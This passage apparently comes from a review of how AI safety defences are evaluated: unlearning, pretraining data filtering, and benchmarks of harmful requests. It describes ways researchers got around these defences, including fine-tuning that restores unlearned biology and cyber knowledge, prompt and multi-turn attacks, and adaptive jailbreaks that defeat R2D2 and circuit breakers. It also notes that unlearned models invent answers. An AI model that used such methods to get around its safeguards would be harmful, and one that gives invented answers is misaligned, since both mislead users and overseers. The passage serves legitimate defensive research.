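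The recovered scores have the same weakness as the original ones because they come from the same four-option questions. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on these questions by always picking the longest option. A model that recovers from 30% to 54% may therefore have regained some ability to exploit clues in the options, along with some biology knowledge. Regaining that ability cannot explain the recoveries above 60%, which restore nearly everything the original model could do on the test, with or without clues. But it does suggest that part of the original drop in scores was not a loss of biology knowledge.

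Łucki and colleagues also describe two related experiments. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the unlearned facts, then tested them on others with no direct connection to the retrained ones. This separates relearning from recovery, because learning one fact should not restore another unless the second is still in the model. RMU and two other methods failed this test. Che and colleagues used existing attacks on eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all eight susceptible to varying degrees.

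A stricter design adds a control model that never learned the material, to measure anything the training text itself might teach. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) used this design in *SHRED* to test their unlearning method of the same name on facts about invented authors. They trained each model on a small part of the forget set and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answers across the whole set. It rose by 0.05 in the control, 0.15 in the SHRED model, 0.47 in the NPO model and 0.67 in the RMU model. Nearly all of RMU's rise must therefore have come from knowledge still in the model.

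This result is less directly relevant to weapons knowledge than the biology tests, because the researchers first trained the models to memorise the invented facts, and knowledge picked up from thousands of scattered papers may behave differently. They also seem to have run RMU with more than one setting, since it left most of the invented facts in place in their main comparison, while the relearning test starts from a model that had apparently lost them. For biology, data filtering provides the equivalent control, a model trained from the start without the hazardous texts.

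### Asking the model again

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether an attacker who can only send messages can recover unlearned knowledge by asking again. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B: RMU, NPO and gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set less probable. On the first try, all the unlearned models scored between 25% and 32% on WMDP's biology questions.

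In one experiment, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, ruled out that option and let it choose again, which made chance 33%. On the second attempt, the NPO and gradient-ascent models were correct 51% to 68% of the time. They had clearly retained a good deal of biology knowledge, and their original scores at chance gave almost no indication of how much. The RMU models were correct only 35% and 37% of the time, and 35% is indistinguishable from guessing.

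A real user could not copy this experiment exactly, because the researchers used the answer key to decide when to tell the model it was wrong. They also asked every model to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right, which anyone can do. Scores for the Llama models treated with NPO or gradient ascent rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The corresponding Zephyr models reached 37% at most, and neither RMU model improved.

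Pan and Wang don't take this as proof that RMU erased anything. When told it was wrong, the Llama RMU model changed its answer only 18% of the time and the Zephyr one 33%, compared with at least 97% for the original models. They suspect the RMU models have become rigid on these topics and unresponsive to correction. But rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly when the researchers ruled out their first answer and made them choose another. Given the recoveries from the weights, the most likely explanation is that the facts are present but the distorted activations keep the model from using them in conversation.

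Another of their results fits this explanation. They held a short conversation with each model about WMDP's biology questions, then asked it an unrelated MMLU question. MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 23% for the Llama RMU model and from 54% to 25% for the Zephyr one. A conversation about sociology did not cause such a drop. Łucki and colleagues similarly describe RMU as adding persistent noise once it detects hazardous content. Losing some virology knowledge would not explain why a model then fails at history. A biology student who asks one question about viruses could therefore get worse answers for the rest of the chat.

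### Answers that the forget set never contained

The tests so far concern whether the knowledge can come back, but Hu and colleagues examined whether the forget set contained it at all. For each WMDP question, they searched the forget set for any of the longer words in the correct answer. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

A shared word is weak evidence that a passage teaches what a question tests. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged four to be coincidences. Only one passage taught something that would help answer its question. In one of the coincidences, a question about where to place a protective value in memory matched a passage about the addresses of network devices because both contain the word "address". Another question asks for the output of a short program. No forget set could supply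 that answer, because the model has to work through the code.

From these five, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set teaches the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very rough. If one in five of the 46.1% are real matches, the share is 9%, but a sample of five is consistent with anything from almost none to about a third of the questions. The word search can also miss real matches because it ignores answers made up of short terms. They did not check any biology matches by hand, but the high figure there makes sense because the biology forget set includes the papers that the question writers used. The mismatch is large in cybersecurity and probably much smaller in biology.

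Hu and colleagues are a little unfair in presenting this as a failed assumption in WMDP, because Li and colleagues never claimed that the forget set covered the questions. Li and colleagues wanted methods that could remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge after seeing a limited sample of it. Hu and colleagues also have an interest in the criticism, since their method lowers the cybersecurity score by only about 3–5 points and they regard the test as outside the method's scope.

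The mismatch still affects what a fall in the score can mean. Suppose the forget set covered 15% of the cybersecurity questions, and CUT brought those to chance and left the rest unchanged. If Zephyr-7B was about as accurate on the covered questions as on the rest, its score would have fallen by less than three points, but it fell by 18. Most of the fall must then come from questions the forget set did not cover, including ones that test the reading of code. Either the method generalised to related hacking knowledge, as Li and colleagues intended, or it disrupted the model's handling of the whole subject.

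The losses in ordinary computer security and virology make disruption the more likely explanation, and Hu and colleagues favour it too. Either way, the unlearning might hinder an attacker. But on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a method that removes only what it is shown would score worse than one that damages the whole subject, so researchers who compare methods on this score alone will tend to prefer the less precise one.

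### When suppression may be enough

Li and colleagues have a good reply to the recoveries of unlearned knowledge. The attacker in their threat model sees only the model's answers, and so gains nothing from facts that the model cannot express, whether or not the model still contains them.

Most of the re-tests aren't direct evidence against this reply. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed more access than RMU was designed to withstand. The experiments by Deeb and Roger and by Hu and colleagues involve further training, which someone in an ordinary chat can't do. Łucki and colleagues did bring the RMU model's score back to 53.9% by placing text before the question, and a chat user could type in such text. But they needed the weights to find it, and someone attacking a private model would have to find such text without them.

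Two re-tests bear on the reply. Pan and Wang tested models through conversation, and RMU held up while the other two methods did not. Doshi and Stickland (2024), as summarised by Łucki and colleagues, used only prompts and recovered moderate amounts of knowledge from models treated with RMU or LLMU, another unlearning method. These results suggest that RMU makes hazardous knowledge harder to reach through an interface, though some can still be recovered. However, they come from small models and mostly from multiple-choice questions, whereas a determined attacker would ask open questions and spend far longer on them.

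Some companies also let customers train a private copy of a model through the interface. This weakens the reply considerably, because Łucki and colleagues were able to undo RMU by training on unrelated text. A customer with no interest in weapons might restore the knowledge by accident. Li and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed that the company apply unlearning after the customer's training. The company would have to do this for every customized copy and check that the copy still does what the customer wanted.

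A low WMDP score also doesn't show what an interface user would see instead of the hazardous answer. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) find in *Unlearners Can Lie* that RMU models may invent an answer instead of indicating that they lack the knowledge. An invented protocol might waste an attacker's time, but it could also mislead a doctor. Li and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers the original model, which would reduce the harm to experts but not to ordinary users with a question about viruses.

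The reply doesn't apply to open-weight models, for which Li and colleagues claim only that unlearning would stop people from misusing the model as released. It took little to bring the score back, so unlearning protects these models against careless users and not much else.

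## Filtering training data: a harder test with the same questions

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, but most of it seems to stay in the weights. Data filtering keeps hazardous texts out of training, so there should be nothing to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with the same biology questions that had made unlearning look successful, but also trained their models further on biology text and tracked how fast the scores rose. The filtered models resisted this training for much longer than models with other safeguards. Undoing the filter still took little compute, and the filtered models could use hazardous information given in the prompt.

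### Building the filter

The training text ran to more than 400 million documents, so the main filter had to use very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword blocklist. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's forget set and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

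This blocklist misses little but raises many false alarms. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the documents with the targeted biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained that biology. The list includes harmless terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". To keep harmless documents in the training data, the researchers added a second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which makes the final decision on flagged text. Even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

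Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase, which contained more scientific papers and instructions. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

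Filtering did little visible damage to general performance. The average score on four tests fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

### Multiple choice favours circuit breaking, cloze favours filtering

The study mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without another form of adversarial training. It lowered the score slightly more than filtering did on the robust multiple-choice questions, but filtering lowered the score slightly more on the cloze questions, which never show the options together.

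The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the cloze questions. The strong filter lowered this to 24.4% and the weak filter to 26.8%, both indistinguishable from guessing. The filters therefore removed practically all the knowledge this format could detect, but the unfiltered model had shown little of it, scoring only 11 points above chance. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the same filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

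One attack in the study suggests why the formats give different results. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal activations that would make it answer correctly. These changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general heuristics for answering multiple-choice questions, which would not help in the cloze format.

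If they are right, part of the filtered models' remaining multiple-choice score may come from test-taking skill too. Circuit breaking could then look better in this format because it disrupts everything a model does with biology text, including comparing four options. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it holds, the multiple-choice score makes the less precise method look better here, as it may among unlearning methods.

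The failed attempt to teach the models false biology supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tried two sets of rewritten papers, one with errors that a layperson would miss and one full of garbled school-level cell biology. These texts often raised the biology scores. They slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions, but did not help on the other tests. The researchers conclude that simple proxy tests like theirs can confound such experiments.

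### Why a relearning curve is better evidence than one score

A single score can't separate hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, but a relearning curve, which plots the score against the amount of further training, can help. If A(n) is a model's accuracy after n more tokens, the number to look for is

$$N^{*} = \min\{\,n : A(n) \ge A_{\text{unfiltered}}\,\}$$

the amount of training it takes to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model with hidden knowledge should catch up quickly, perhaps even on unrelated text, as the unlearned models did. A model that never learned the facts has to acquire them from the new text, so its curve should rise slowly on relevant text and stay flat on irrelevant text.

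O'Brien and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They fine-tuned the models on WMDP's forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as the models with safeguards added after training. Most earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps.

They then repeated the exercise with harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. As with the unlearned models, recovery after training on unrelated text means that much of the knowledge was still there. Companies that train an open-weight model on their own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking without meaning to.

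The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the original training text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that as an upper bound on the text needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate the computing cost at under $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

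O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much training, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They expect attackers to find it harder to get the text to train on, and cite the cost of making WMDP. But that cost includes paying experts to write and check questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the forget set consists of published papers. The argument is stronger for genuinely hazardous material, which is scarcer and takes expertise to recognise, but the study did not use any.

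The speed of relearning can also mislead. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-tested the published models and found that technical choices could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage without changing what either model knew. They call the original resistance an artifact, but their evidence is narrower, with 293 training updates and three random seeds, compared with 10,000 steps in the original. In the comparison where the filtered model caught up on the training questions, it still scored lower on held-out questions (54% versus 60%), although the gap is within the noise.

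Their result shows that slow recovery under one attack doesn't guarantee slow recovery under another, which O'Brien and colleagues also accept. It doesn't show that the filtered models contained the knowledge all along. The flat curve on Wikipedia text is therefore useful separate evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing two recovery speeds.

### Answers from a supplied passage

A model doesn't need to have memorised a fact if the attacker can paste it into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

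The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version. Filtering removes stored facts but leaves the model able to read. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract they were given contained the answer, because the abstract itself triggered the scrambling. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection against the attacks in the study.

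No defence withstood further training followed by open-book questions. This is unsurprising, because further training undoes circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied with the question. An attacker who has the weights and the right papers can get around both defences.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model gives limited uplift in this situation, because anyone who can find the passage can read it without the model. That is fair for questions whose answers are in a single abstract, which are the only kind this test asks. The open-book test doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice who needs someone to explain twenty papers or work out which of them matter.

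The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a database of dual-use biology only when the model is serving vetted researchers.

### One set of papers behind every test

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's forget set as the source of the blocklist terms and the open-book questions, as training data for the classifier, and as the text for relearning. The set includes source papers for the WMDP questions, so the filter targets the vocabulary of the test's sources, and a fall in the WMDP score shows that the filter removed the material those questions cover. Hazardous knowledge expressed in other vocabulary could have passed through the filter without affecting any of the scores.

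However, the overlap makes the relearning result more impressive, because the filtered models took a long time to improve even when the attack trained them on some of the papers that contain the answers. An attacker whose text was less relevant would presumably need more of it.

The researchers say they did not try to draw their own line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge, and adopted WMDP's instead. Because almost all the labelled examples were scientific papers, they also had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles on the same subjects, so that the classifier would recognise the content in other forms.

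Scale is the other main limit. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size, scores 72.4%, and the Grok models score higher still. None of the models in the study had been trained as chat assistants. A much stronger model might reconstruct missing facts from the biology that the filter leaves in, and these experiments can't show how often.

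### What developers have filtered and measured

O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers say they filter hazardous text but don't give precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect. Other filters target different content. The filter described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* removes personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the developer leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

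Anthropic has published more. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a classifier that removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. They measured the result on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they report this as a 33% reduction. The percentage is the share of the model's lead over chance that disappeared:

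$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

The fall of 2.9 points is larger than the stated error of 0.4 on each score, but it is a small change in a model that had little relevant knowledge to start with. Chen and colleagues left testing resistance to further training for later work, so there is no relearning curve.

A proxy can also fail earlier, when researchers choose a classifier. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on synthetic documents, using a model's answers to WMDP questions to produce the harmful examples. The best classifier needed too much compute to run on the full training text, so they tried it as a second check on text that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. WMDP scores then rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

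### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge

Some researchers filter a harmless subject instead, because small models know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering only the medical tokens within them.

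On medical text, the largest token-filtered model predicted the next word about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

In Rathi and Radford's tests, the filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade free-form answers to common health questions. Token filtering cut correctness by a factor of ten or more, while document filtering had a milder effect. Models that score near chance on multiple-choice exams can therefore still differ in how well they answer a person's question.

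Their relearning results are less favourable to document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues'. The largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much further training to recover as a model treated with RMU, but the document-filtered one needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and reported a factor of more than ten, but they compared filtering with circuit breaking. The two studies also differ in model size, subject and measure, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

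How quickly a filtered model recovers may depend heavily on what is measured. In *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as its proxy, a filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up with the unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. Adding a training signal that suppresses medical knowledge raised this to 2.09 million tokens. Both figures are based on how well the model predicts medical text. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns their facts, so a recovery figure is of little use unless the researchers say which ability recovered.

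### Localising knowledge instead of deleting text

No classifier labels every document correctly, so all these filters remove some useful science or leave some hazardous text in. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead proposes steering what the model learns from labelled text into a chosen subset of its parameters, then erasing those parameters. The experiments use biology articles as the unwanted knowledge. Training on unlabelled biology articles mostly changed the same parameters, which suggests that the method tolerates some labelling errors.

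*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised components. The method moves hazardous knowledge into components that the developer can remove. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this has an advantage over filtering, because a single training run can produce both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

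### Filtering harmful behaviour

Filtering seems to work less well when the target is a behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues used a classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether two of that project's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one unfiltered, would comply with harmful requests. The filtered model resisted further training only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

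O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not from picking up a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which it can show without knowing any rare facts. This explanation fits both sets of experiments, though the models in the second set were small. It also implies that good results on WMDP are weak evidence of whether filtering would improve a model's refusals.

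### Filtered models of proteins and genomes

Developers of biological models, which train on protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, already use filtering as their main safeguard. The makers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants, out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works by training versions of the protein model ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

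The tests measured how well each model filled in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, but mostly preserved it on other proteins. In the largest model, the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects fell by 0.124 across 31 viral datasets.

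That average combines very different results across virus families. Retroviruses were the only family with a clear drop, of 0.342, while the drop for the family that includes influenza was just 0.018. A developer who reported only the average would make the filter's protection seem much broader than it was.

Further training also undid the protection, restoring the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, although the cost rose with model size. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a faster recovery in another biological model, whose predictions for a withheld viral species reached a reference level within 50 training steps, or less than an hour on one processor.

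Maiwald and colleagues call their measures proxies. They add that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk for this kind of model, so even the 0.342 drop for retroviruses can't be converted into an amount of harm prevented.

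## Fixed lists of harmful requests

Refusal training and filters need a different test from the multiple-choice questions used for unlearning and data filtering. Researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. This is closer to a malicious user's experience than multiple-choice questions are. But the count depends on which requests are on the list and which jailbreaks the researchers try, and an attacker can change both. Defences with attack success rates below 10% on these lists have failed most of the time when other researchers attacked them differently.

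### How a list-based test runs

In HarmBench (Mazeika et al.), an attack method first turns each request on the list into one or more prompts. The simplest method sends the request unchanged, and the others wrap it in a jailbreak. The model then answers every prompt, and a judge labels the answers. HarmBench fixes the length of each answer at 512 tokens and has the model always choose the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer.

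The choice of jailbreak can change the result more than any other part of the test. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* covers ten commercial models and two lists of requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, and one jailbreak raised this to 86.0%. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that four of seven small open models gave no harmful answers to direct requests, while disguised requests succeeded on all seven. This second result is less certain because Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated their judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge rated only 7.1% of the answers to requests disguised by encoding or similar tricks as fully harmful.

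### AdvBench and HarmBench

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GCG attack and released AdvBench. The benchmark contains about 500 harmful instructions and about 500 harmful strings, which are texts that an attack tries to make the model reproduce word for word. Most later papers use only the instructions. The researchers wrote some examples by hand, had an uncensored language model generate many more in the same style, and picked from the results. This is a quick way to get a long list, but many of the instructions are near-duplicates. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced another automated attack, cut the list to 50 for this reason.

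HarmBench's 510 requests are more varied:

| Kind of request | Number | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A short request with no context, modelled on lists like AdvBench |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |
| Contextual | 100 | A request that refers to a supplied passage |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request that refers to an image |

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 combine the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a summary, then wrote requests that would break those rules. Developers may tune their methods only on the 100 requests outside the reserved test set. The requests fall into seven subject categories, one of which combines chemical and biological weapons with drugs. The others include harassment, misinformation and copyright violations, so a developer worried about weapons learns little from the overall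 attack success rate and should look at the rate for that category.

A request tests protection against uplift only if the answer would give the attacker something new. One member of the HarmBench team took 20 requests sampled from each of three lists and searched Google for ten minutes per request. The searches satisfied half of the AdvBench requests, 55% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, and none of HarmBench's contextual requests. With samples this small, zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, but the difference is still large enough to matter. A model that learns to refuse AdvBench's requests is often withholding information that a search engine provides.

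The models in the HarmBench comparison also did considerably worse on contextual requests than on the rest. A defence tested only on short, searchable requests could therefore seem more effective than it is against contextual requests, which matter more.

### R2D2

R2D2, the defence released with HarmBench, trains a model against attacks that keep adapting to it. Earlier adversarial training used a fixed set of attack prompts, which can become less effective as the model changes. GCG produces better prompts by editing them step by step to make a chosen opening of a compliant answer more probable. But it takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with seven billion parameters, far too slow to repeat from scratch throughout training.

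Mazeika and colleagues got around this by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them a little at a time:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five GCG steps on each against the current model.
2. Update the model so that the target string becomes less probable after these prompts and a fixed refusal becomes more probable.
3. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations to preserve general ability.
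4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For an attack prompt x, target string t and model f, the two losses in the second step are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The full run took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Generating the attacks alone would have taken over 1,300 hours, at eight new prompts per update and 20 minutes per prompt.

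The R2D2 model resisted GCG better than any other model in the comparison, but Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat had lower attack success rates when averaged across all attacks. R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr-7B, a comparable model without the defence. Its weaker results against attacks unlike GCG would be expected, because its training loss penalises GCG's own objective. The defence probably also reduced general ability a little, since the R2D2 model scored 6.0 on the conversation test MT-Bench and a comparable model scored 6.5.

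### Circuit breaking

Many different jailbreaks lead to similar harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built on this in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that accompany harmful text, so in principle it should work however the attacker got the model to start producing that text. The method resembles the unlearning technique RMU.

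The researchers first collect a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, and a retain set of ordinary conversations and correct refusals. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a small number of trainable weights to the working copy. During training, both copies process each text, and the losses compare their activations h at chosen layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

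The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on harmful text therefore turns the new activations away from the original ones until the cosine between them reaches 0. RMU pushes activations towards a particular random direction, whereas circuit breaking accepts any direction unlike the original. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text from changing. Training starts with almost all the weight on the harmful text and gradually shifts weight to the ordinary text. If a successfully protected model starts a harmful answer, its output soon becomes nonsense.

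The average success rate of a range of attacks on HarmBench requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Scores on MT-Bench barely changed. The researchers had removed training examples whose wording closely matched HarmBench's standard requests, so memorised requests can't easily explain the drop.

### What independent re-tests found

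*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against R2D2, using an attack adapted to each model tested.

Circuit breaking held up better against automated attacks that work through text, but not against human attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024), human red teamers attacked several defences over the course of a conversation and succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. Automated attacks that use one message had single-digit success rates against these defences in the original reports. Since the requests were the same kind as before, the low original rates must have come largely from the choice of attacks.

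*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports a 100% success rate for an attack that requires access to the model's weights. This matters much more for open-weight models than for models behind an interface. The original paper had tested an attack of this type and reported good resistance, so the re-test also shows how much a result can depend on how well defenders set up the attack on their own method.

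R2D2 does resist GCG, and circuit breaking does stop many automated jailbreaks, as originally measured. But a success rate under a few attacks depends on the attacks chosen, so it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the model.

### What a run without failures can prove

Even with the attacks held fixed, a list has limited statistical power. Suppose a model refuses all n requests on a list. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

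$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 requests, the bound is 2.95%, so a run with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%. For the 410 requests in HarmBench's test set, the bound is about 0.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 requests.

This calculation assumes that the requests are independent draws from the population of interest, and near-duplicates break that assumption. The formula gives a bound of 0.6% for the 520 instructions in the released AdvBench file. If only 50 of them are really distinct and the model responds the same way to near-duplicates, the bound is about 6%.

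The bound is even weaker for a particular danger. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, includes 200 harmful queries, of which 15 concern genetic engineering, 4 chemical synthesis and 3 chemical warfare agents. Zero failures on the three chemical warfare queries would only bound the failure rate for that topic at 63%, and a single figure for all 200 queries would hide this.

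Small lists cause similar problems when researchers compare defences. Niloy and Rahaman tested their defences on 20 prompts per model. Adding a reminder to refuse harmful requests cut the attack success rate on one model from 50% to 10%, or from ten successes to two. With two successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%. They also scored the defences with a judge that they say has known defects.

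The harder problem is that attackers don't choose requests at random. They concentrate on the requests and wordings most likely to work, and no statistical bound for typical requests applies to requests chosen this way. A larger list of the same kind narrows the bound but doesn't solve this problem.

### Retries

A list-based test usually gives each attack one scored result per request. Attackers can keep trying. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

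$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts would therefore fail against most attackers who spend an afternoon making that many.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, reports the chance of getting past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt. The chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. The first model takes meaningfully more effort, but a patient attacker could make either number of attempts.

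Attempts are rarely independent, though. If a test finds an average success rate of 0.5%, every request might have a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, in which case retrying works as in the formula. Or one request in 200 might always succeed and the other 199 always fail, in which case retrying never helps. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by trying each request once. They would have to repeat each request many times and report the results for each one. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes their later ones more likely to succeed than the formula assumes, although account bans can limit how many attempts they make.

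*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across a whole class of requests), which is closer to what an attacker cares about. Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost rather than suggesting that none exists.

A US government test shows that persistent users can get past chatbots' safeguards. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as attackers and used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), safeguards triggered on all four platforms, yet investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. A test that tried each request only once would have counted many of those early refusals as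 successes for the safeguard. The GAO ran too few trials to compare the platforms, and it did not measure whether the chatbots helped more than an ordinary web search would have.

### When the list becomes a training target

Once a list is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. The requests appear in papers, code repositories and forum posts, often with model answers beside them, and later models train on text from the web. *SWE-Duel* (2026) argues that programming benchmarks begin to leak into training data from the day of their release. The same should apply to AdvBench, but a leaked list of harmful requests could teach a model to refuse those particular sentences, whereas a leaked programming test inflates its apparent skill.

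A defence can overfit to a benchmark even if none of the benchmark's requests leak into its training data, because most lists share a style. Their requests tend to be short, blunt and openly criminal. A developer who generates new training requests in that style still trains the model to refuse the kind of sentence HarmBench contains, even after removing every request that also appears in HarmBench. HarmBench's reserved test set doesn't help, since the same team wrote it to the same specification.

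Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent leaks, but this means outsiders can't check whether the requests are realistic, varied or correctly judged. A compromise would be to test each defence on a public list and on newly written requests about the same subjects, then publish the attack success rate for each. A much higher rate on the new requests would suggest that the defence is overfitted to the public list.

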